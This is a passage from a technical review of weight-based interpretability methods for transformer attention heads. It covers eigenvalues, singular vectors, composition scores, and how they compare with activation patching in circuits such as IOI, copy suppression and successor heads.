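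A simpler objection for the IOI circuit is that the eigenvalue score averages over the whole vocabulary, while the claim is only about copying names. A head could copy every name and still have many negative eigenvalues because of how it treats other words, or it could score high and fail to copy names. The name columns of the full table show directly whether a head copies names, to the extent that the embedding approximates what the head receives.

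Elhage and colleagues made more convincing use of eigenvalues when they studied induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. If this account is right, their OV tables should copy, and their attention should be high wherever the token before the attended position matches the current one. Information about that previous token can reach an induction head only through an earlier head that moves it forward one position. So the product of the induction head's QK matrix and the earlier head's OV matrix, written as a table of tokens, should match each token with itself. All the induction heads had very high eigenvalue scores on both tables.

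They argued that choosing these heads for their strong connection to the earlier head did not guarantee the result. The strength of a connection has no sign, so a strong connection could just as well have made the heads avoid matching tokens, and the selection did not require the OV tables to copy.

### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simpler pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For a head in GPT-2 small it gives

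$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k\, v_k^\top$$

When the head attends to a position with residual stream $x$, the $k$-th piece takes the dot product of $x$ with $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result in the direction $u_k$. The $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_k$. To interpret a piece, one can multiply $u_k$ by the unembedding to find the tokens whose logits the piece raises, and compare $v_k$ with the embeddings to find the tokens that trigger it.

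Applying the singular value decomposition directly to the two-token table $M$ shows that the table mostly turns token 2 into token 1, which the eigenvalues did not show. The piece with the larger singular value, 5.19, has reading direction (0.19, 0.98), almost entirely token 2, and writing direction (0.98, 0.19), almost entirely token 1. It accounts for 99.9% of the sum of the squared entries. In a copying table, the reading and writing directions of each important piece would correspond to the same tokens.

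Singular vectors exist for matrices of any shape, so they can also be computed for MLP weights. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses them as an alternative to training a second model to interpret the first. But a decomposition always produces directions, whether or not they function as units in the model. If two singular values are equal, applying the same rotation to their left and right singular vectors gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are close, a small change in the weights can thoroughly mix the vectors. A researcher who finds a clear theme in one singular vector should therefore check how far its singular value is from the neighbouring ones.

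Several studies have treated singular vectors as the model's features, the properties of text that it represents internally. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* notes that this practice lacked a sound justification. The paper finds robust alignment in a model whose features researchers can observe directly, then derives conditions under which alignment should be expected. This makes the practice more reasonable, but researchers still have to check whether those conditions hold in an ordinary language model.

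Reading only the first few singular vectors can also miss important parts of the weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices and finds departures at both ends of the range. Where the weights depart from randomness, their singular vectors overlap with directions along which the activations vary. A piece with a small singular value can still have a large output, because the output also depends on the size of the input. For example, a piece with a singular value of 0.5 that receives an input of 20 writes a vector of length 10, twice as long as one with a singular value of 5 that receives an input of 1.

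### The composition score

A table or a decomposition describes one head at a time, but a circuit also has connections. Suppose an earlier component writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a later one reads from it through a matrix $R$. Whatever the first component writes has the form $Wy$, and the second turns it into $RWy$. If $RW$ is zero, nothing the first writes can reach the second directly. To measure how far the product is from zero, Elhage and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and divided by the norms of the two matrices:

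$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$C$ lies between 0 and 1 because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. For two heads, $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $R$ depends on how the later head uses the information: $W_{QK}$ if the information affects the keys, $W_{QK}^\top$ if it affects the queries, and $W_{OV}$ if the later head passes it on. Elhage and colleagues call these cases K-, Q- and V-composition.

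Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended the score to neurons and to the embedding and unembedding matrices, in order to map every possible connection in a model. The derivation shows what the score measures. Write both matrices in terms of their singular vectors:

$$R = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k\, r_k^\top, \qquad W = \sum_\ell \omega_\ell\, w_\ell\, b_\ell^\top$$

Here $r_k$ is a direction the reader reads, $w_\ell$ a direction the writer writes, and $\rho_k$ and $\omega_\ell$ are the singular values. Multiplying the two sums gives

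$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \rho_k\, \omega_\ell\, (r_k^\top w_\ell)\, a_k\, b_\ell^\top$$

The vectors all have length 1, so $r_k^\top w_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between the two directions. The matrices $a_k b_\ell^\top$ are orthogonal to one another and have norm 1, which means that the squared norm of $RW$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by $\lVert R \rVert_F^2 = \sum_k \rho_k^2$ and $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = \sum_\ell \omega_\ell^2$ gives

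$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\rho_k^2}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{\omega_\ell^2}{\sum_j \omega_j^2}$$

The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the directions the writer uses most strongly are also those the reader amplifies most. A single neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so for two neurons $C$ is the absolute cosine between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads.

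To judge a score one needs to know what unrelated components would get. Suppose a random rotation, with all rotations equally likely, turns everything the writer writes. Each $w_\ell$ then becomes a random vector of length 1 in the $d$ dimensions of the residual stream. Take any set of $d$ perpendicular axes that includes $r_k$. The squared cosines between the random vector and these axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages $1/d$. Since the weights $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ also add up to 1, the average of $C^2$ is exactly

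$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. Wang also derived the exact variance, so one can express any score as a number of standard deviations from chance.

Two heads can overlap completely and still have a low score. Suppose one head writes to exactly the 64 dimensions that the other reads from, and both use every direction with equal strength. In the formula, 64 pairs of directions then have a cosine of 1 and a weight of $1/64^2$ each, so $C^2$ is 1/64 and $C$ is 0.125. $C$ can reach 1 only if each component uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

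Beating chance is also weak evidence that a particular connection is unusual. In the models Wang mapped, 70–89% of head pairs were far from the chance level, some well above it and others well below. Training seems to give heads a structure that random rotations lack, so a researcher who wants to single out one connection should compare it with other pairs in the same model as well as with chance.

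The score has no sign, and it doesn't depend on the overall size of the two matrices because it divides by their norms. It also treats all input directions as equally common and leaves out whatever happens between the two components. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. If such a component sits between the two, it may remove the first component's output before the second reads it, and the score would be the same.

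Software bugs can also make weight readings wrong, as happened with Elhage and colleagues' diagram of the connections in their two-layer model. To save time, their software changed the order in which it multiplied matrices. This doesn't affect the nonzero eigenvalues, but the diagram used norms, and the norms of $AB$ and $BA$ can differ. The faulty diagram happened to show the kind of connection that induction heads rely on and hid others. The corrected diagram kept the link to the earlier previous-token head, but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

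### Normalisation, early layers and the embedding

In larger models these readings become approximate. Layer normalisation leaves a scale factor that depends on everything in the residual stream at a position. Two heads that feed the same later component at that position get the same factor, so one can compare their direct contributions. But Elhage and colleagues warn that routes through different sets of layers are not easily comparable, because each is rescaled differently.

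Early MLPs are harder to account for. Elhelo and Geva mention a variant of the OV table in which researchers pass each embedding through the first MLP before multiplying it by the OV matrix. This still requires no prompts, since one can run the MLP on each vocabulary item separately, but it cannot include what earlier heads add from the surrounding words.

Elhelo and Geva tested how well their scores from the weights match what heads do when Llama-3.1 8B runs. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England", recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word, and correlated the results with the scores across heads. When they forced each head to attend only to that word, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.46 for matching products with companies and 0.44 for works with locations. Because attention was fixed, the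 QK matrix cannot explain the low correlations. A likely cause is that the residual stream at the last word no longer resembles the word's embedding, though the table also omits the head's bias terms, which may contribute.

Allowing normal attention made little difference to the correlation for names but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.36 for a word's last letter. This is reassuring for the IOI circuit, since name copying seems to be one of the functions that can be read most clearly from the weights, at least in this much larger model.

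In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) found a head function that the embedding hides. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. The model takes these 40-dimensional vectors in place of tokens and embeds them in a 128-dimensional residual stream. The OV tables in the last layer are easy to read because they look like negative identity matrices, so the heads subtract what they attend to. In the first layer, nearly all the heads attend to the previous vector, which suggests copying, but their combined table has no visible diagonal.

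Bhargav and Gu then applied the first layer's OV matrices to vectors from the residual stream. The outputs were close to the inputs multiplied by 2.1 to 2.5, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect fit). For random vectors, the average $R^2$ was 0.60. So the heads do copy, but they copy vectors that occur in the model better than arbitrary ones. Reading the weights alone would not have revealed this difference.

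To explain the missing diagonal, they measured how much of the output lay outside the embedding space, the part of the stream that the embedding can reach. They found 84.15%, and described this as the share of the information that the first layer's OV circuits move. But the figure is a ratio of vector lengths, and the embedding space has only 40 of the 128 dimensions. A random vector would have about $\sqrt{88/128}$, or 83%, of its length outside, so the measurement is not evidence that the heads write disproportionately to the outside space. It is also hard to reconcile with the $R^2$ of 0.83 unless much of the input already lay outside, for example because the stream carries information about position. It does show that a table restricted to the embedding space would omit most of what these heads write.

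### Superposition and unused connections

Models can represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. The pressure to do this is considerable. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

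Superposition makes weak connections ambiguous. If two features have a cosine of 0.1, a head that reads the first will also respond to the second at a tenth of the strength. In the weights, this leak looks the same as a weak connection that the model uses. The leak may be harmless if the two features rarely occur in the same text, but that can only be checked by looking at text. Superposition also makes singular vectors harder to interpret. A matrix of rank 64 has at most 64 of them, all perpendicular, so if a head handles 200 features, some singular vectors will be blends of several.

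A strong connection can also go unused. The two heads may never attend to the right positions on the same text, or the writer may never produce the outputs that the reader is sensitive to. Wang therefore describes his scores as a map of the channels the weights permit, not the traffic on any set of texts. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for a useful function because another head already performs it. A missing entry in one head's table therefore does not show that the model lacks the function.

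### Methods that combine weights with data

A natural way to handle unused connections is to use data to determine which parts of the weights matter. These methods rely to different degrees on activations or ablations, which affects whether they can count as independent of patching.

The least that one can take is a summary of which directions occur. Let $S$ be the average of $x x^\top$ over the residual-stream vectors $x$ in a body of text. A simple data-weighted similarity between the OV matrices $A$ and $B$ of two heads is

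$$\mathrm{sim}_S(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A S B^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(A S A^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(B S B^\top)}}$$

The numerator is the average dot product between what the two heads would write if they attended to the same position. If $S$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the cosine between the entries of the two matrices, which treats all directions alike. Suppose two heads treat one direction identically and a second direction in opposite ways. Their unweighted similarity is 0, but if the stream's variance is a hundred times smaller along the second direction, their weighted similarity is 0.98. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a data-weighted cosine of this general kind to compare OV circuits. This measure needs activations from ordinary text but no ablations, so it can show that two heads would write similar things, but not whether the output depends on either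 of them.

*Beyond Components* (2025) starts from the idea that one head may combine several functions. It computes the singular directions of the heads in the IOI circuit from their weights, then learns masks over these directions on the task. Only a few directions matter. The candidate directions come from the weights, but the method selects among them by switching candidates off and observing the output, which is a form of ablation.

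Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix to explain why the head attends where it does. Their method, ACC++, runs the model once on a prompt and splits the residual stream at the relevant positions into the outputs of all earlier components. Each combination of an earlier component and a singular vector is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention weight, using gradients averaged along a path, much as EAP-IG does. It removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and reports the signals it removed. It then repeats these steps for the heads that produced them, and so on back through the model.

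ACC++ needs no corrupted prompts and no second run of the model, so Franco and colleagues describe it as working without patching. It does not require choosing a replacement text, but it still measures the effect of removing something, though on one head's attention rather than on the final output. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuits averaged 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single singular vector. In an automated test, one language model generated a description for each signal and a judge model checked it against examples. The descriptions beat chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model.

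Parameter decomposition relies on ablation most heavily, even though its results are pieces of the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a version called adversarial parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction:

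$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

A remainder term makes the sum exact. This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and the method chooses among them by ablation. For every position in a text, a second network estimates each subcomponent's importance from 0 to 1. The training procedure then scales the subcomponents down, and can remove those with an importance of 0 entirely. It penalises any change this causes in the model's output. Some of these ablations are random, and gradient ascent selects others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small, both on each text and across texts.

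The damaging ablations can detect two subcomponents that cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output. A test that removes everything supposedly unimportant at once would discard both. Adversarial decomposition has to treat both as important, because it requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents is removed. In the attention layers, subcomponents often extend over several heads, which supports the doubts about treating a single head as the unit of study. But the text and the ablations determine where one subcomponent ends and the next begins, because the exact sum guarantees only that the subcomponents add up to the right weights.

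In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each part has few connections and a person can trace them by hand. To find the circuit for a task, they still pruned the model, looking for the smallest set of parts that could do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation (mean ablation). Mean ablation therefore selects the circuit from the connections that the weights allow. Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions showed that sparsity alone does not make that selection stable.

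## Weight checks on circuits first found by patching

Researchers who compare patching with weights usually examine a head's OV or QK matrix only after patching has picked out the head and suggested a role for it. Elhelo and Geva observe that earlier work had read OV tables only for heads in known circuits or for a single operation. The value of a weight check depends on whether the head could have failed it, whether anyone also scored heads that patching had not picked out, and whether the researchers already knew which answer to expect.

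### The copy score

Wang and colleagues had already seen the name movers attend to names in IOI sentences and raise those names' logits before they examined the heads' weights. To test whether the heads copy names generally, they took the residual stream at each name's position just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. After applying the final layer normalisation, they counted a copy whenever the name's logit was among the five highest of about 50,000. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that counted as copies. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

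The two negative name movers should lower a name's logit instead of raising it, so Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices. A head then counts as copying a name if that name is among the five tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, against 12% for the average head.

The test also depends on activations, because its input comes from running the model through the first MLP. By then the first attention layer may have added information from the surrounding words, and the MLP has applied its non-linear function. The test starts there because later heads seem to identify tokens by the MLP's output and not by the raw embedding. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, removed the original embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's loss (its error in predicting text)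 fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Researchers learned this by running the model, so even the choice of what to multiply the weights by depends on activations.

A copy score near the average would have refuted the label "name mover", but the earlier evidence made that unlikely. If a head raises the logit of "Mary" more when it attends more to "Mary", its OV matrix must be turning something at that position into "Mary". The copy score narrows down what that something is, because the heads would have scored low if they relied on information that the middle layers add at the name's position.

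The comparison with the average head is less informative than it looks. If the average covers all 144 heads, a figure just under 20% is consistent with as many as 30 heads scoring 95%. Wang and colleagues gave no distribution, so a reader can't tell whether the three name movers are among five such heads or thirty. They also knew which answer to expect, although their fixed scoring rule left little room for interpretation apart from choosing five as the cut-off.

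### The other 21 heads

Wang and colleagues tested the weights of only these five heads. The evidence for the other 21 comes from running the model, partly on sequences of random tokens.

| Class | Heads | Main check on the claimed role | Matrix examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy score | OV |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Copy score with the sign reversed | OV |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Patching with altered names and positions | None |
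| Induction heads | 4 | Attention and output on repeated random tokens (two clearly passed) | None |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attention on repeated random tokens (two passed) | None |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Attention on random tokens | None |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Attention and output on IOI sentences | None |

Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for the missing checks. They wanted to test whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positional information. They also wanted to repeat Elhage and colleagues' weight analysis on the induction heads.

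That last check could have misled them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether an induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to. In the IOI circuit, according to Wang and colleagues, later heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the repeated name first occurred. A high copying score would have been evidence that the induction heads copy tokens, which they may well do, but not that they provide this position signal.

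*Case Study* nevertheless concludes that the IOI circuit meets the criterion of structural plausibility. It cites the name movers' OV matrices and the S-inhibition heads' attention to the repeated name, though the latter is an attention pattern and so depends on running the model. The copy scores support the last step of the proposed algorithm, in which the model outputs the remaining name. They provide no evidence about how the model detects the repeated name or steers attention away from it.

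### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads might help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and proposed a broader role that they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted their description of copy suppression.

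They then examined the head's OV table, with the first MLP included:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that entry was among the ten most negative. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The table's pattern also held on real text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

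The QK matrix should make the head attend to the token that the model is about to predict. To test this, McDougall and colleagues put unembedding vectors on the query side:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row of this table stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token in the context. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar table. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the first MLP's output on both sides, and the match was much weaker. For a duplicate token head, the second calculation gave the stronger match, as one would expect.

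Wang and colleagues' reversed copy score could not have separated the two labels, because a head that suppresses every repeated token also suppresses names. The full table could separate them, because head 10.7's entries for most other words would have been unremarkable if it dealt only with names. The weights thus supported the sign of the effect found by patching, but showed that the word "name" in the label reflected the sentences Wang and colleagues had used. McDougall and colleagues also found that 10.7 was the strongest head in GPT-2 small at opposing the continuation of repeated random sequences, which contain almost no names.

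Even this wider label may be too narrow. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the head suppressed a related form of the word more, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

To measure how much of the head's behaviour their account explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. From what the head writes about each attended token, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the head's output for the rest with averages. They scored the result by

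$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{kept}}{\overline{D}_{removed}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{kept}$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the model's normal predictions and those with the reduced head, and $\overline{D}_{removed}$ is the same distance when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its mean. The account explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attended tokens gave 95.2%.

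When McDougall and colleagues scored the absolute change in loss instead, the score fell from 76.9% to 45%. They also applied the procedure to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other heads too, so 76.9% is less striking than it would be if an ordinary head scored zero.

The QK part of the account is also weaker than one would expect from the 95.2% result, because that test kept the head's own attention weights and only filtered the tokens. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the query that points along the token's unembedding vector, as in the QK table. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. Adding related words and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised the figure to 61%. The head does attend to tokens that the model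 is predicting, but it relies partly on a signal missing from the table, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what that signal represents.

They chose the head because they knew from earlier work that it was negative. Their most convincing comparison with unselected heads comes from a different model, GPT-2 medium. They computed the QK table for every head, and the two that stood out most were among the three heads that pushed hardest against the correct name in IOI. Any head could have stood out, so this agreement is harder to attribute to selection than anything found by examining head 10.7 alone.

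McDougall and colleagues also used weights to examine how later heads compensate when the name movers are removed. They multiplied a name mover's OV matrix by a later head's QK matrix and tabulated the result for 141 names. According to these tables, the negative heads attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, and the backup heads attend less. Without the name movers, the negative heads should therefore suppress the name less and the backup heads should copy it more, and both changes would help restore the answer. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

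McDougall and colleagues then removed the name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output, and most backup heads hardly changed. The tables gave the right sign for the connection, but these heads must read the name movers' output from some other direction in the residual stream.

### Two roles for the same heads

Ortu and colleagues proposed a different role for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the other negative name mover. They studied prompts in which a false statement conflicts with a fact the model has learned, and suggested that the two heads suppress the falsehood. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this proposal with general copy suppression.

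A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and asks the model to complete the same sentence. GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 5,274. When they boosted random heads in the same layers by moderate amounts, the model mostly still repeated the false answer. So these particular heads matter, but the result fits both proposals.

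Campregher and colleagues then put the true answer in the prompt and applied the same tenfold boost to the heads. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, boosting them should not have reduced accuracy, so they suppress copied tokens whether or not they are true.

This was predictable from the OV table, because a token's column is the same in a true sentence as in a false one, so the head could distinguish the two only through its attention. The later intervention could have refuted the role that McDougall and colleagues had inferred partly from weights. But the tenfold boost puts the heads well outside their normal range, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often they suppress true answers in ordinary use.

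The same study contains a much weaker weight check. Campregher and colleagues had selected heads in Pythia-6.9B whose influence varied with the topic, and they listed the tokens associated with the leading singular vectors of those heads' OV matrices. Head 20.18 affected answers about places and languages, and its tokens matched those topics. Head 21.7 affected answers about organisations, but its tokens were about food, clothing and hobbies. They still considered the results consistent with their earlier findings. They knew each head's topic beforehand and set no rule for what counted as a mismatch, so it is unclear which tokens would have counted against those findings. They also showed no lists for ordinary heads, so a reader cannot judge how often a theme like "places" appears by chance.

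### Induction heads

Researchers identified candidate induction heads from their attention patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by copying and by prefix matching, its term for attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

In the small models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, the eigenvalues supported both behaviours for every induction head. Mostly negative eigenvalues on either the OV or the QK side would have refuted the proposed mechanism. The researchers knew which sign to expect, but they could not adjust it to suit the result because it followed from the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues add that induction heads are a subset of copying heads. A researcher could therefore conclude from the OV table alone that a head copies, but would need the QK side to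 call it an induction head.

In larger models, researchers have tended to look for the behaviours themselves. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scored every head of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, for prefix matching and copying on random sequences, which avoids the problem of examining only heads already singled out. But like Wang and colleagues' tests of the IOI induction heads, it studied the model's behaviour on input sequences rather than its weights.

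A head can score high for a role without the model depending on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured prefix matching in eight small models. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. The researchers then set that head's output to zero and compared the drop in in-context copying with the drop from removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models, two from the Pythia family and one from OPT, but weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family. With only 24 comparison heads, the lowest possible p-value was 1/25, or 0.04, and all three significant results had that value. Removing the MLP in the same layer often did as much damage or more. Other induction heads may take over when the best one is removed, in which case that head would still perform its role in the intact model even though removing it does no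 harm.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used weights rather than patching to find heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They computed the OV table, again with the first MLP included, for heads across a range of models. They tested tokens from eight ordered sequences, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head succeeded on a token if the next item in the sequence had a larger entry than any other item in that sequence. They called a head a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens, and they found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

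The researchers chose the right answers in advance, but they applied the same rule to every head, and a model could have had no head that passed. The rule is lenient in that "Tuesday" has to score higher than only the other days, and could still rank far below thousands of unrelated words. The numbers from 1 to 200 also make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head that could increment numbers but not days or months would pass. To address this, Gould and colleagues also report separate scores for each sequence in three of the models.

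They then checked whether the model uses the head in ordinary text. They removed the direct effect of head 12.0, the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 random passages from the model's training data. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction in loss that the head provided. The head also helped complete acronyms, for instance by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". Some of its benefit came from copying, and some from favouring any later item in a sequence. Another 28.7% fitted none of these categories.

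The label "successor head" is therefore right but incomplete. The OV table shows the head's preference for later items, which have larger entries than earlier ones. It does not show the head's acronym behavior, because the token list contained only tokens from ordered sequences. Even when researchers score every head, they find only the functions they test for.

### Roles and membership

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) groups copying, induction, copy-suppression and successor heads together as heads with interpretable QK and OV circuits. These are all successes, and a researcher who examined the weights of a head identified by patching but could not interpret them would probably have had little to publish. The literature is therefore a poor guide to how often such checks fail.

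One remedy would be to have someone score all the heads without knowing which ones patching had picked out. A language model would be a bad choice of scorer for the IOI circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and head numbers. The answer contains mistakes, such as attributing the work to Anthropic when Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research. But a model that already associates the circuit with name movers cannot independently discover from the weights that some heads copy names.

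A weight check on a head selected by patching can give good evidence about what the head does when it attends to a token, provided the check uses a fixed rule and compares the head's score with those of ordinary heads. It can also correct the head's label, as it did for head 10.7. It is much less useful for deciding which heads belong in the circuit, because it may lead researchers to drop a head or its label but cannot identify heads whose weights they don't examine. When Elhelo and Geva scored every head in their models, they found the known heads for several operations and others that earlier studies had not reported.

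Passing the check also doesn't show that a head belongs to the circuit. Many heads may copy names, and the copy score doesn't show which of them GPT-2 small uses in an IOI sentence. Researchers selected those heads by patching, so any mistake in the selection carries over to the list of heads whose weights they examined. *Case Study* puts the overlap between the IOI circuits from patching and from weights at about 0.61, but it labels the figure an estimate, gives no source for it, and states that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. To make one, researchers would have to derive a list of heads from the weights without using the list from patching.

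## Circuits predicted from the weights and then tested

Since 2024, several researchers have started from the weights, computing a score for every head or every pair of components and selecting the highest. They then run the model to check whether removing or altering the selected components has the effect they expected. Because they do not use patching to select components, its selection errors cannot affect the list, which may also include heads that patching missed.

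A prediction from the weights is weaker evidence when the researchers already knew the circuit. Someone familiar with the IOI circuit could choose a score because it ranks the IOI heads highly, or could test only the high-scoring heads whose role is already known.

### Heads chosen by function

Elhelo and Geva came closest to a blind prediction. They computed relation scores for every head in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For 13 relations they also wrote a prompt that requires the relation, such as "The capital of France is". In five of the models, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They kept zeroing more heads until accuracy reached zero, no head with a positive score remained, or they hit a limit of 150 heads (250 in the largest model).

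They used two controls. One was to remove the same number of random heads. The other was to remove the relation heads and test the model on different relations. These are some of their results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
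| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| General copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

Testing the same heads on other tasks is a better control than removing random heads, because Elhelo and Geva drew the random heads from the whole model. Most relation heads lie in the middle and upper layers, where removing any head may do more damage to the answer. The heads for capitals and names pass the other-task test easily. The result for comparatives is less clear, because removing those heads also hurt the other tasks. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, but in 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than the drops in both controls.

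The experiment provides stronger support for the ranking of heads than for the 15% threshold for saying that a head implements a relation. Only 23 heads in Pythia 12B pass that threshold for copying names, but the ablation could remove up to 150 heads.

Elhelo and Geva chose the threshold by comparison with randomly initialised heads, not to reproduce a known circuit, and looked up the known heads only afterwards. In GPT-2 small, their scores identified all the name movers and negative name movers, along with 25 heads with similar functions that earlier studies had not reported. In GPT-2 medium they found 46 such heads. Most of the heads that qualify as name copiers by their weights had therefore not been identified in that role by patching. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may be active in related tasks, which is plausible but would need separate tests.

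They also tried to find functions without a list of relations. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens that the OV matrix stretches most and the five highest entries for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads, and in 80% of cases human raters agreed with it about whether a pattern was present. This search assumes less in advance than the one with fixed relations, but the raters could judge only whether a description fitted the listed tokens, not whether the model uses the function.

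Relation scores cannot describe every head. Elhelo and Geva note that their method does not cover positional functions, because these cannot be expressed as pairs of tokens. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mainly pass on a position, so researchers can only find them in the weights by looking at how heads connect.

### Splitting a head into components

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed ordinary composition scores for connections that path patching had established in the IOI circuit. These connections did not reliably score higher than connections to random heads. Merullo et al. then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each one separately against the later head.

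The formula for the composition score shows why this can help. If $C_\ell$ is the score of component $\ell$ on its own and $q_\ell$ is that component's share of the head's total squared weight, then

$$C^2 = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

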